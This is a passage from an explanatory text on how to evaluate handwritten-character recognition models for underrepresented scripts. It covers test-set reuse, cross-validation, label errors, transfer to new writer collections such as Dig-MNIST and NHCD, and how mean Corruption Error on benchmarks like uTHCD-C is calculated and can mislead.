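Reporting several scores per model may make reusing a test set riskier, because many more models can then set a record on at least one score. This weakens the argument, discussed by Allouah and Duchi (2026) in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, that reuse does little harm because researchers respond only to clear new records. Allouah and Duchi staged attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using thousands of submissions. When the attacker saw results for separate tasks, its model ranked first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials, compared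 with 49% when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. It is not known how often this problem occurs in ordinary research. A script benchmark that lists accuracy by character, writer and type of image damage also gives models many scores on which to set a record.

### What cross-validation repairs

With cross-validation, the group could split the invented benchmark's 20 writers into five sets of four and train five networks, testing each on a different set and training it on the other 16 writers. The combined result would cover 800 images from 20 people instead of 160 from four. At the within-writer correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the effective sample size would rise from about 54 to 271. The result would also depend much less on which four writers were in the test set.

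Any two of the five networks share 12 of their 16 training writers, so their scores are not independent. The spread between the scores therefore does not reliably show how much the result would vary with new data. Because cross-validation produces five networks, the average score describes the training procedure rather than any one network.

Choosing settings by the cross-validated score creates the same bias as choosing them on a fixed test set. Fregonara and colleagues drew a new split for every run, and tuning on the test set still raised the average. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the settings separately for each training portion by splitting it again, and use the outer test part only for the final score. This takes more computing time, but the amount is manageable for a few thousand small images.

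Changing how a dataset is split cannot correct wrong labels or show how a model performs on a different collection. Leakage between splits also remains unless all of each writer's images are in the same split.

### Wrong labels and duplicates

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. A program flagged images whose labels were implausible given a trained model's predictions. Five people then judged each flagged image, except in the two largest sets, where they judged only a sample. An image counted as mislabelled if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. By this test, 15 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits (0.15%) were mislabelled. For ten of these a majority chose another label, and the other five had no clear answer. The share was 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and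 about 6% in ImageNet. These are lower limits, because nobody checked most of the images that the program hadn't flagged. *Confident Learning* (2019) also reports plain label errors among MNIST's training digits.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first with the original labels fell to 29th with the corrected ones. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculate that the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by about six percentage points. A new script benchmark with few expert readers to check it could plausibly have more label errors than MNIST.

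A duplicate image causes leakage if it appears in both the training and test data, and it counts double if both copies are in the test set. Yadav and Bottou found only three duplicate digits in the entire NIST collection, and MNIST's makers had already removed the only one that affected their set. Northcutt and colleagues found several duplicates in Caltech-256, a collection of photographs, that they had not seen reported. Dataset builders can easily check a small dataset for exact copies, since a computer can compare all the images quickly.

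### When nearly every model scores above 99%

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them. The best model in Yadav and Bottou's comparison misread 24 of the 10,000 public MNIST digits. At least 15 labels in the same test set are doubtful, so a large part of those 24 errors could be correct readings or ambiguous digits. A model that reads every clear digit correctly still loses points on the ten whose labels are plainly wrong. A model could reach 100% accuracy only by matching the labellers' mistakes, so a perfect score would be suspicious.

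The Burmese digit network is in a similar position, with 47 errors on 27,561 images. If the test set had the same share of wrong labels as MNIST, about 41 labels would be wrong. Two rounds of checking may well have reduced that number, but Aung and colleagues do not estimate how many remain. In about half of its errors, the network confused the two circle-shaped digits, zero and one. If a writer accidentally closed the gap in a one, it would look like a zero but still be labeled a one.

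A few readers of Burmese could read all 47 images in several minutes without seeing the labels. A better model could improve only on the digits that they read easily and whose labels match their readings.

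## What happens when a model is tested on a second collection

To test claim 4 (a new collection), researchers run a trained model on a dataset in which other people wrote the same script under other conditions. They call the test zero-shot if the model gets no training on the new images.

### Kannada digits from Bangalore and California

Vinay Prabhu included a second collection for testing in *Kannada-MNIST*. For the main collection, he recruited 65 native Kannada speakers in Bangalore who use the language's numerals every day. Each filled a sheet with 1,280 cells, 128 for each digit, which made 83,200 images. The MNIST format needs only 70,000. When he chose these at random, a small convolutional network scored above 99%, about the usual level for MNIST. He attributed the high score to leakage and decided to divide the data by writer instead.

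Prabhu also wanted the test writers' handwriting to be difficult, so he ranked all 65 writers using a network trained only on Latin digits. This works because zero is the same circle in Kannada and Latin, and the Kannada three and seven both look much like a Latin 2. For each writer, he measured how reliably the network classified the zeros as 0, the threes as 2 and the sevens as 2, then averaged the three results. The eight writers with the lowest averages became the test group, and the next 47 became the training group. He excluded the ten with the highest averages.

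A network trained on the 47 writers classified 96.85% of the test digits correctly. Accuracy fell from above 99% both because the test writers were new to the network and because they were the hardest ones available, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Testing on eight new writers chosen at random would have isolated the effect of unfamiliarity. Because the test writers were unusually hard, 97% probably understates the accuracy on a typical new writer from Bangalore. The ranking was also based on only three digits, which affected the result. Zeros and sevens account for 186 of the 315 errors, while a writer with unusual sixes, a digit with two common forms, could have been ranked as easy.

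Prabhu's further test set, Dig-MNIST, comes from eight volunteers in Redwood City, California. The same network read 76.17% of their digits correctly.

| | Bangalore test set | Dig-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 8 of 65, chosen as hard to read | 8 volunteers aged 20 to 40 |
| Practice with the digits | Daily use | Many had never seen them before |
| Paper | A3 sheet | Squared letter-size pad, about half the area |
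| Scanner | Konica, 4,963 by 3,509 pixels per sheet | Dell, about 1,600 by 2,000 pixels, set to darken |
| Overall accuracy | 96.85% | 76.17% |
| Zeros read correctly | 91.3% | 60.7% |

These accuracies come from the paper's tables. The abstract has 96.8% and 76.1%, and the main text has 97.13% and 76.2%, but the differences are too small to matter here.

Chance does not plausibly explain a fall of 21 points, even though the 10,240 images come from eight people and are equivalent to fewer than 160 independent images at the within-writer correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier. But the writers, their practice, the paper and the scanner all changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall. To separate the effect of practice from that of equipment, researchers would also need samples from daily users writing on the Californian pads and beginners filling in the Bangalore sheets.

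Volunteers in California had presumably written the Latin zero all their lives, and the Kannada zero is the same shape, so lack of practice can't explain why the network misread nearly four in ten of their zeros. Prabhu reports that smudges and printed grid lines got into the Dig-MNIST images and that some volunteers wrote over the edges of their cells, so the cropping program cut off strokes. On 1,280 digits by a single author from an earlier project, the network read 84% of all digits correctly but only 61% of the zeros. Many of the misread images there contained stray pixels or broken strokes, although most were still legible to a person. Equipment and cropping probably explain a good part of the fall on zeros, unless Californians also draw them differently. How much lack of practice contributed to the errors on other digits is still unknown. The raw scans are public, so someone could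 at least remove the grid lines and run the test again.

Whether a model needs to cope with unpractised writers depends on its use. An office in Karnataka that processes forms from daily users of the numerals doesn't need this ability. Dig-MNIST changes both the scanner and the writers, and only the change of scanner is relevant to that office. An app that teaches the numerals would be used almost entirely by beginners. For an endangered script such as Chakma, much of the handwriting may come from people with only some practice. Even for these uses, a model can't be expected to classify every image correctly. Prabhu notes that some Dig-MNIST images could belong to either of two digits, and he gives no figure for how many of them a Kannada reader would get right.

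### Devanagari models that tie at home

A transfer test of a single network can't show whether another model would have lost less accuracy. In *Barnamala*, Thapa and Karki (2026) tested several models on the same new collections. Their home dataset, DHCD, covers 46 Devanagari characters (36 consonants and ten digits) written by school students, with 78,200 training and 13,800 test images. Their own network, also called Barnamala, has 1.1 million weights. They trained it by distillation, using both the correct labels and the probabilities that nine larger networks assigned to each class.

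One test used the digits in CMATERdb, a dataset with different writers, paper and scanners. Barnamala classified 76.6% ± 3.7 points correctly, presumably over five training runs with different random seeds. A comparison network without distillation scored 62.7%. Thapa and Karki describe the two networks as tied on DHCD and conclude that the distilled one preserves more structure when the data change.

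The comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper doesn't report the comparison network's score on the collection it was trained on, how many times it was run, or how much its results varied. If they varied between runs as much as Barnamala's, the random seed alone would be unlikely to explain a 14-point gap. But the comparison network had trained only on the digits, whereas Barnamala had trained on all 46 characters, so the extra consonants may have helped as much as the distillation did.

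Thapa and Karki took two precautions that any transfer test needs. CMATERdb has dark strokes on a light background and DHCD has the reverse, so they inverted the new images before testing. Otherwise, the score would mostly have reflected this difference in file conventions. They also checked for images that appear in both datasets by comparing them as strings of bits and flagging pairs that differed in five bits or fewer. They found none, although the closest pair differed in six bits, so a threshold of six would have flagged at least one pair.

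They then trained Barnamala on CMATERdb images. Retraining only its last layer raised the accuracy to 85.4%, and fine-tuning, which is further training of the whole network, raised it to 97.8% after 30 rounds. Neither figure measures transfer, because the training data now included the new collection. The fine-tuned score does show that nearly all the CMATERdb digits are legible, so bad images can explain only a small part of the original 23% error rate. Fine-tuning is also the obvious remedy for a library or office that can label some of its own pages.

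The tie between Barnamala and MallaNet is better documented. MallaNet, a network with 17.3 million weights, had held one of the best published scores on DHCD. Thapa and Karki rebuilt it from its description. The rebuilt network made 40 errors on the DHCD test set, while five runs of Barnamala made between 34 and 39, and the difference was not significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.345). Thapa and Karki then ran both models on Prashanth and Mehta's 22,500 Devanagari numerals and on NHCD, a 2012 Nepali dataset with the same 46 characters as DHCD.

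| Test images | Barnamala | MallaNet |
|---|---|---|
| DHCD, all 46 characters (home) | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Prashanth and Mehta's numerals | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| NHCD, digits | 95.8% | 58.9% |
| NHCD, consonants | 72.3% | 10.4% |

The consonant scores need some caution. Both models' accuracy was close to zero on four pairs of similar consonants, which Thapa and Karki attribute to differences between Indian and Nepali handwriting. But a model that couldn't tell two letters apart would still get about half of them right by guessing. One would expect near-zero accuracy if the two datasets had swapped the labels within each pair, an easy mistake because Latin transcription often spells both letters the same way. If those eight consonants scored zero and every consonant had the same number of images, Barnamala read about 93% of the other 28 correctly. Correcting swapped labels would still leave MallaNet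 at 33% or lower.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the gaps. Thapa and Karki describe NHCD as independently collected in one place and as sharing DHCD's origin in another. They trained MallaNet only once, and they suspect that its fixed brightness scaling makes it sensitive to contrast, so some of its losses may come from image preprocessing. They also built the model that performed best. The seven-point gap on Prashanth and Mehta's numerals is smaller and probably more typical.

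Even so, the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because it appears within Barnamala's own runs. On the home test, the number of errors had a standard deviation of 2.1 in 13,800 images, or 0.015 percentage points. On CMATERdb the spread was over 200 times as large. Many different sets of weights do almost equally well on the home test, but their accuracy can differ widely on thicker strokes or images from a different scanner. Home scores near 100% therefore give very little basis for choosing among them.

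### Census employees and high school students

The digit collection later used to make MNIST originally came with its own transfer test. In 1992 the Census Bureau and NIST invited companies and universities to try their recognition systems on isolated characters. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) report in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* that participants received an optional training disc and later a test disc, and that 26 groups returned results. About half of the systems read more than 95% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 98.5% for a person.

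The training disc contained handwriting from permanent Census field staff, and the test disc contained handwriting from 500 high school students. Grother calls the staff motivated and the students "variously motivated", and notes that the students crossed their sevens in the European manner far more often. Systems trained only on the staff's handwriting generally did worse on the students' handwriting than systems trained on additional data.

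To measure the effect under controlled conditions, Grother took 500 writers from each group, trained a type of nearest-neighbour classifier on 450 of them and tested it on 50 others, both within each group and across the two. The classifier trained on employees' digits misread 1.7% of other employees' digits and 6.8% of the students'. The one trained on students' digits misread 3.8% of other students' digits and 3.5% of the employees'.

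Having all four figures makes it possible to separate two things that a single transfer test confuses. Write E(A→B) for the error rate after training on collection A and testing on collection B. Then

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The first bracket measures how much harder B is even for a model that trained on it. The second measures how much error is added by training on the wrong collection. From employees to students, the error rate rises by 5.1 points, of which 2.1 come from harder digits and 3.0 from the mismatch. In the other direction, the mismatch adds 1.8 points, but the employees' easier digits subtract 2.1, so the error rate falls by 0.3 points and the model wrongly appears perfectly robust. Prabhu's experiment has no classifier trained on Californian digits, so its 21 points can't be divided in this way.

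It is less certain that the people caused the difference. The older software that NIST used to cut out the employees' digits failed more often on touching characters. Of a possible 65,000 digits from each group, 53,449 by employees and 58,646 by students remained, so the employees' set may have lost more of its difficult cases. The pattern also did not extend to letters. For lowercase letters, the classifier trained on students' writing had a higher error rate on the other group's writing (25.9%) than the classifier trained on employees' writing did (23.5%). Grother therefore treats the difference between the populations as only a possible explanation.

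MNIST's creators removed this mismatch by mixing the two groups. According to the description quoted by Yadav and Bottou, they put digits from 250 of the students in each of the training and test sets, then filled the rest of both sets with employees' digits. MNIST scores therefore no longer reflected the shift that NIST had just measured.

The mixture can also hide differences between the groups. Yadav and Bottou found that the employees' clean digits, about half of the usual test set, contribute little to the total error. If they contributed nothing, LeNet5's overall error rate of 0.82% would mean a rate of about 1.6% on the students' digits.

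Datasets that copy the MNIST format for other scripts have test sets that match their training sets, and their builders usually had no second group of writers to hold out. Dig-MNIST restores a natural shift by adding a separate file. For MNIST, the recovered writer records now let anyone train on digits written by the employees and test on digits written by the students.

### One scribe in two libraries

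One library's leaves of the Coptic manuscript described earlier were scanned and the other's were photographed, so models can be tested for transfer between the two sets while the writer stays the same. Quattrini and colleagues trained eleven recognition models on lines from each library and tested them on both. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text.

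The most accurate model had nearly the same error rate within each library, 7.5% for the scans and 7.6% for the photographs. Its error rate was 14.4% when it was trained on scans and tested on photographs, and 19.9% when it was trained on photographs and tested on scans. The two sets are about equally hard for a model trained on the set it is tested on, so by the formula above almost all of the increase comes from the mismatch, 6.9 points in the first case and 12.4 in the second.

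The mismatch comes from the characters as well as the imaging. The scanned leaves contain 31 graphemes that never occur in the photographed ones, so a model trained only on the photographs can't output them. Quattrini and colleagues think this is why training on the photographs transfers worse. The common graphemes are about equally frequent in both sets, so the missing ones are probably too rare to explain most of the errors, but the paper doesn't count them separately. Converting all the images to grey lowered both cross-library error rates by about two points, so differences in colour explain only a small part of the loss.

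Training on both libraries lowered the error rate to 6.0% on the scans and 4.7% on the photographs. The combined training set was about twice as large as either alone, so the gain reflects both more data and more varied data. The distinction may not matter much in practice. A scholar with time to transcribe another thousand lines would do well to take them from the library whose leaves the model still has to read.

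### A sample of one collection

A single new collection can refute a robustness claim, just as a single new writer can. A loss of 20 points is enough if the collection was properly prepared. A good result is harder to interpret. The new images may be easier, as the employees' digits were for the classifier trained on students' digits, or they may happen to differ from the first collection in ways that don't affect this model.

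For claim 4 in general, the unit is the collection, just as for claim 3 it is the writer. If a model has accuracies a₁ to a_k on k new collections, with mean ā, the usual estimate of the variance between collections is

s² = Σ (a_i − ā)² / (k − 1)

With one collection the denominator is zero, so the data contain no information about how much the next result might differ.

Thapa and Karki tested Barnamala on three collections of digits, and it scored 76.6% on CMATERdb, 79.3% on Prashanth and Mehta's numerals and 95.8% on NHCD. Someone who tested it only on NHCD would have reported a loss of about four points and could reasonably have called the model robust. With only CMATERdb, the loss would have been 23 points. The three scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and a conventional 95% interval for the average over all such collections would extend 26 points either side of 84%,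 past the maximum of 100%. Three collections are too few to estimate that average usefully, and these are hardly a random sample, because all three are public sets of neatly isolated digits and so resemble DHCD more than a shopkeeper's ledger would.

The problem is much smaller for anyone who knows where the images will come from. An archive that wants to read its own registers needs a few hundred labelled characters from those registers, written by as many different hands as possible, because it doesn't have to estimate performance on collections in general. Wilkinson and colleagues also advised buyers of recognition systems in 1992 to test any system thoroughly on data from their own application.

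## What artificial image damage shows about robustness

Few underrepresented scripts have a second collection to test on. Reusing the existing test images takes less work. Researchers use a program to blur them, add noise or lower the contrast, then measure how much accuracy the model loses. Papers on the subject call each kind of damage a corruption.

### ImageNet-C and MNIST-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, whose design later benchmarks followed. They wrote programs for 15 kinds of damage, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet's validation photographs, producing 75 damaged versions of the set. They ask researchers not to train on these kinds of damage, because the score is meant to measure how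 well a network classifies images with damage it was not trained on.

Mu and Gilmer (2019) adapted the idea to handwritten digits in *MNIST-C*. From 31 candidate types of damage, they kept 15 that lower networks' accuracy, leave the digit readable, could plausibly occur and differ from one another. A simple convolutional network read 99.22% of the clean digits correctly and, according to the paper, averaged 91.21% over the whole benchmark, which includes the clean digits. Over the 15 damaged sets alone, the published figures average 90.7%. More than half of the errors on those sets come from two of them, digits shifted off-centre (56% read correctly) and digits reduced to outlines (67%). Because Mu and Gilmer selected damage that lowers networks' accuracy, the average does not estimate accuracy on digits from any real source.

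They also found that further training on one kind of damage raised accuracy on that kind to about 99%. Training on 30 of the 31 kinds raised average accuracy on the remaining kind only from 90.4% to 91.7%. A good score on familiar damage is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this problem now affects ImageNet-C itself, because the web images used to train large models already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. This makes it hard to tell whether such a model's high score reflects general robustness or exposure to the test damage, so they built six new kinds of distortion. Training on blur makes sense for an archive whose pages are blurred, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how well the model will handle stains.

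### How mean Corruption Error is calculated

Some kinds of damage are much harder than others, and a plain average would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a reference model. Let E_c,s be the model's error rate on damage type c at strength s, and R_c,s the reference model's. The corruption error for that type is

CE_c = (E_c,1 + E_c,2 + E_c,3 + E_c,4 + E_c,5) / (R_c,1 + R_c,2 + R_c,3 + R_c,4 + R_c,5)

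Mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over all corruption types. A lower score is better, and the reference model scores 1, or 100 when a paper uses percentages.

ImageNet-C's main measure, mCE, divides a model's error rates on damaged photographs by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, which means it makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on these photographs. But it also makes far fewer errors on clean ones, 23.9% compared with 43.5%. A second measure, relative mCE, subtracts each model's clean error rate before dividing, so it compares only the errors that the damage adds. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy and that robustness had barely changed.

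Relative mCE can mislead in the other direction, by favoring a classifier that makes more errors on clean images. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) presents a digit classifier that matches images to stored templates. Its relative mCE is 34.1%, compared with 99.9% for ResNet-18, but it misreads 11.7% of clean digits, while ResNet-18 misreads 0.9%. ResNet-18 would therefore be better for processing mostly clean forms. Zhang's test set has the same name as Mu and Gilmer's, MNIST-C, but it contains MNIST digits damaged with the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at five strengths, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

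### Nine networks on damaged Tamil characters

Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, brought the method to Tamil, a script of southern India and Sri Lanka. They started from uTHCD, a collection of 90,950 images of 156 characters by 753 writers. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels. Their ten kinds of damage are:

- three kinds of noise: Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, shot noise, which imitates random variation in the light reaching a sensor, and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values;
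- Gaussian blur and defocus blur;
- elastic distortion, pixelation, reduced contrast and rescaling;
- stroke thinning, which they designed for handwriting. A program reduces the character to a skeleton one pixel wide and then thickens it again by a set amount.

Each kind of damage was applied at five strengths. Nine network architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet photographs, were trained further on undamaged Tamil characters. The main experiment used five-fold cross-validation, so each character image was in the test set once, where it appeared clean and in 50 damaged versions. All the networks saw the same damaged images. The folds are balanced by character, but the same writer can appear in both the training and test data. VGG16-BN, an older and much larger network, is the reference.

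In the table, ± is the standard deviation over the five folds. The last column is calculated from the paper's rounded accuracies and excludes Gaussian and shot noise.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Gaussian noise (standard deviation 30) | Published mCE | mCE without Gaussian and shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Swin | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.90 |
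| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 84.7% | 0.91 ± 0.16 | 0.70 |
| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 94.7% | 0.98 ± 0.16 | 1.05 |
| VGG16-BN | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 | 1 |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 94.9% | 1.10 ± 0.15 | 1.04 |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 68.4% | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 0.88 |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 11.2% | 1.55 ± 0.22 | 0.86 |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 0.7% | 1.85 ± 0.33 | 0.97 |

All nine networks score between 95.7% and 97.8% on clean characters, but their mCE values range from 0.75 to 1.85. MnasNet's clean score is slightly higher than VGG16-BN's and does not indicate how badly noise affects it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, MnasNet classifies 0.66% of characters correctly, close to the 0.64% expected from guessing among 156 characters.

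The paper does not establish why some networks collapse. Their architectures differ, but the procedures that produced their pretrained weights may differ too. When training stops could also matter. Preethi and colleagues stopped training each network after seven rounds without improvement on a validation set. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained photograph classifiers under a similar rule and found that the share of accuracy they kept under natural shifts closely tracked the number of rounds they had trained for. Accuracy levelled off before robustness did. If the same happens with Tamil characters, part of the difference between two architectures could be due to one having trained for longer.

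### One score for ten kinds of damage

Two of the ten kinds of damage produce most of the gap between the best and worst networks. The paper's accuracies, averaged over the five strengths, are enough to check this. Under Gaussian noise ShuffleNet reads 25.7% correctly and VGG16-BN 86.1%, so ShuffleNet's corruption error is

(100 − 25.7) / (100 − 86.1) = 74.3 / 13.9 = 5.35

For shot noise the ratio is 2.81. The other eight ratios lie between 0.58 and 1.22 and add up to 6.87. ShuffleNet's mCE is then

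(5.35 + 2.81 + 6.87) / 10 = 1.50

The published value is 1.55, presumably because Preethi and colleagues calculated it separately for each fold before averaging. Without Gaussian and shot noise, the result is 6.87 / 8 = 0.86. ConvNeXt's result rises from 0.75 to 0.89 without them, because its ratios for the two kinds of noise are both 0.19 and the other eight add up to 7.09. Excluding the two kinds of noise therefore reverses the order of the two networks.

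A gap of 0.03 is too small to call ShuffleNet the more robust network. But ConvNeXt's lead of 0.75 points over it, half of ShuffleNet's total, depends entirely on their results for Gaussian and shot noise. On the other types of damage, EfficientNet comes first at 0.70, mainly because it recognizes 96.8% of low-contrast characters while ConvNeXt recognizes 61.5%. Someone working with faded ledgers would therefore have good reason to try EfficientNet first, although ConvNeXt has the best overall score.

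Gaussian and shot noise also rank all nine networks in exactly the same order, and the two kinds of blur do so with one exception. The average therefore counts much the same weakness twice. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes this problem and argues that a robustness estimate varies a lot with the choice of damage in the benchmark. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, one of the 253 pairs of damage types had a correlation above 0.90 and another seven had correlations of at least 0.80. Its builders kept all the types, arguing that two kinds of damage can lower accuracy equally for different reasons and need different remedies. That is a good reason to report both types, but a weaker reason to count them separately in an average.

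Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over kinds of damage according to how often each occurs in the real world. The mCE gives every kind the same weight because nobody knows those frequencies in general. An archive might know them roughly for its own pages. If a share w_c of its images has damage of type c, and A_c is the accuracy on that type, the relevant figure is

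A = Σ w_c · A_c

with undamaged images included as one of the types. For an archive with many faded pages and little sensor noise, this could favour a different network from the one with the lowest mCE.

The choice of reference model also changes the order of the models on the Tamil results, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do. With VGG16-BN as the reference, ConvNeXt scores 0.75 and EfficientNet 0.89, calculated from the rounded accuracies, and lower is better. With EfficientNet as the reference, EfficientNet scores 1 by definition and ConvNeXt scores 1.96. EfficientNet misreads so few low-contrast characters (3.2%) that ConvNeXt's 38.5% counts as 12 times the error, and this one ratio dominates the average. The plain averages of the error rates are almost equal, at 31.2% for ConvNeXt and 31.5% for EfficientNet.

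Averaging over strengths also loses information. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of photograph classifiers changes with the amount of contrast reduction, and that a single global average does not capture this. The accuracies for each type and strength of damage are more useful than the mCE, and Preethi and colleagues have released theirs.

### What the five strengths contain

The settings for some types of damage also affect the average. Preethi and colleagues report that the two strongest levels of stroke thinning are identical, so one of its four distinct levels counts twice. The mildest level redraws each character's skeleton with strokes about nine pixels wide in a 64-pixel-wide image, which probably makes many characters bolder. Networks lose little accuracy at any level. VGG16-BN still averages 95.8% accuracy, so its errors on thinned strokes mostly reflect how well it reads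 undamaged Tamil characters.

The program rescales each image to an intermediate size and back. The two mildest settings use intermediate sizes of 128 and 64 pixels, both at least as large as the original, and the paper acknowledges that they do little damage. VGG16-BN's accuracy averages 57.2% over the five settings. If it keeps its clean accuracy of 97% on the two mildest, it averages only about 31% on the other three.

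At the strongest level, the program shrinks the character to 8 by 8 pixels. Many of the 156 characters may be impossible to tell apart at that size, and misreading an image that no longer shows which character it was is not a failure of robustness. Mu and Gilmer inspected their damaged digits to make sure people could still read them. The Tamil paper reports no such check, so some of the errors it counts may not be failures of robustness. Impulse noise may also make characters unreadable, since no network correctly identifies more than 23% of those images on average.

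### Damaged characters by new writers

Preethi and colleagues repeated the test with three writer-disjoint splits, each holding out 226 of the 753 writers at random. For comparison, they used one split of the same proportions that did not separate the writers.

ConvNeXt's mCE stayed at 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over the three partitions. EfficientNet's rose from 0.88 to 1.14 ± 0.11 and GoogLeNet's from 0.97 to 1.13 ± 0.24, so both went from better than the reference to worse. MnasNet's rose from 2.08 to 2.65 ± 0.59.

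Three partitions are too few to establish that the two networks changed rank relative to the reference. With three values, a conventional 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of it. EfficientNet's interval runs from 0.87 to 1.41, which includes both 1 and the earlier 0.88, and GoogLeNet's is more than twice as wide. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the three partitions draw on the same 753 people.

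Using VGG16-BN as the reference network also complicates the comparison, because its mCE is 1 under both protocols whatever happens to its accuracy. Seven of the other eight networks have a higher mCE with new writers, which could mean that they perform worse on damaged characters in unfamiliar handwriting, or that VGG16-BN performs unusually well on them. The paper reports only mCE values for this test, so readers can't tell how far accuracy fell. ConvNeXt and Swin rank best and ShuffleNet and MnasNet rank worst under both protocols, so this broad division is better supported than the order of the networks in between.

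### Why such tests are worth running

Artificial damage has advantages, particularly for a group with little money. Nobody has to recruit writers or label anything, since a blurred character keeps its label. The program produces the same damaged images for every laboratory. It also changes one thing at a time, whereas the writers, paper and scanner all changed together in the Kannada test. Every damaged image has an undamaged original, which allows a paired comparison.

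The tests can expose failures that clean images don't reveal, as with MnasNet. Mu and Gilmer found another case among networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Earlier work had shown that one such network resisted these changes on MNIST by in effect turning every pixel black or white, with the cutoff at half brightness. When a program brightened the digits, this network's accuracy fell to 45%, and a similarly trained network's accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten digits.

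A small benchmark can detect a collapse this large. A network at chance level would correctly identify only one or two of the invented group's 160 test characters after noise is added. But damaging the images adds no new writers, so the group still couldn't be used to rank two similar networks.

The collapse refutes any claim that the network withstands noise in general. It matters for a particular archive only if the scans contain noise that strong. Scans of dark ink on clean paper probably contain much less.

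### Whether artificial damage predicts natural damage

Preethi and colleagues state that their results do not establish how the networks would perform on naturally degraded documents or other Tamil datasets. Using the results to predict either requires evidence that robustness to artificial damage carries over to natural damage, and so far that evidence comes from other kinds of images.

In the largest early study, Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. But their natural shifts included new collections of photographs, and there is little reason to expect training on blurred images to help much with unfamiliar objects or viewpoints. A fairer test compares robustness to artificial damage with robustness to the natural damage it is meant to imitate.

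Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, did this for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They measured each model's performance on clean-weather images damaged by the ImageNet-C programs and on photographs taken at night or in real fog, rain and snow. Average performance on the two had a correlation of 0.759, which they take as support for artificial tests. The individual types varied widely:

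| Artificial damage | Natural condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a damage type's name or resemblance to real conditions is a poor guide to what it predicts. Models that do better on clean images also tend to do better on both artificially damaged and naturally difficult images, which alone would produce a positive overall correlation between the two. A robustness claim therefore depends on whether the artificial test predicts anything that clean accuracy doesn't already predict.

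*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compares DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two systems that work out a camera's path from video. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons when simple changes were applied to each image, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons when the damage took account of the scene's depth. The method used to damage the images therefore determined which system looked more robust. In real recordings, DROID-SLAM did better in rain and winter weather, as tests that combined fog or rain with a contrast change had predicted. DPVO did better in the evening, although DROID-SLAM had done better in the artificial lighting test.

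Two correct predictions out of three are weak evidence, since coin tosses would do at least as well half the time. Each condition also had only one recording, made on a different route from the artificial tests. Still, both studies, which share two authors, found lighting the hardest thing to imitate. Thomas and colleagues point out that a change applied evenly to the whole image leaves out headlights, uneven light and the camera's own adjustments. The contrast setting in the Tamil benchmark has a similar problem in imitating phone photographs of handwritten pages, because it changes every pixel by the same rule, whereas a shadow usually falls across only part of the page.

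Tuning artificial image damage to match real images makes it look more realistic, but models may still rank differently on the two. *CrowdCC* adjusted its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fell within the range it had measured in real bad weather, but it cautions that this does not test whether the ranking of the models carries over.

The experiment closest to document scanning comes from Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They took 1,000 photographs, used software to damage them in 18 ways, and also used versions that a camera had recaptured from a screen or print. Both tests use the same pictures, so differences in content can't explain the results. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it had classified correctly when clean and ranked them by the average probability it assigned to the right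 answer under artificial damage, lowest first.

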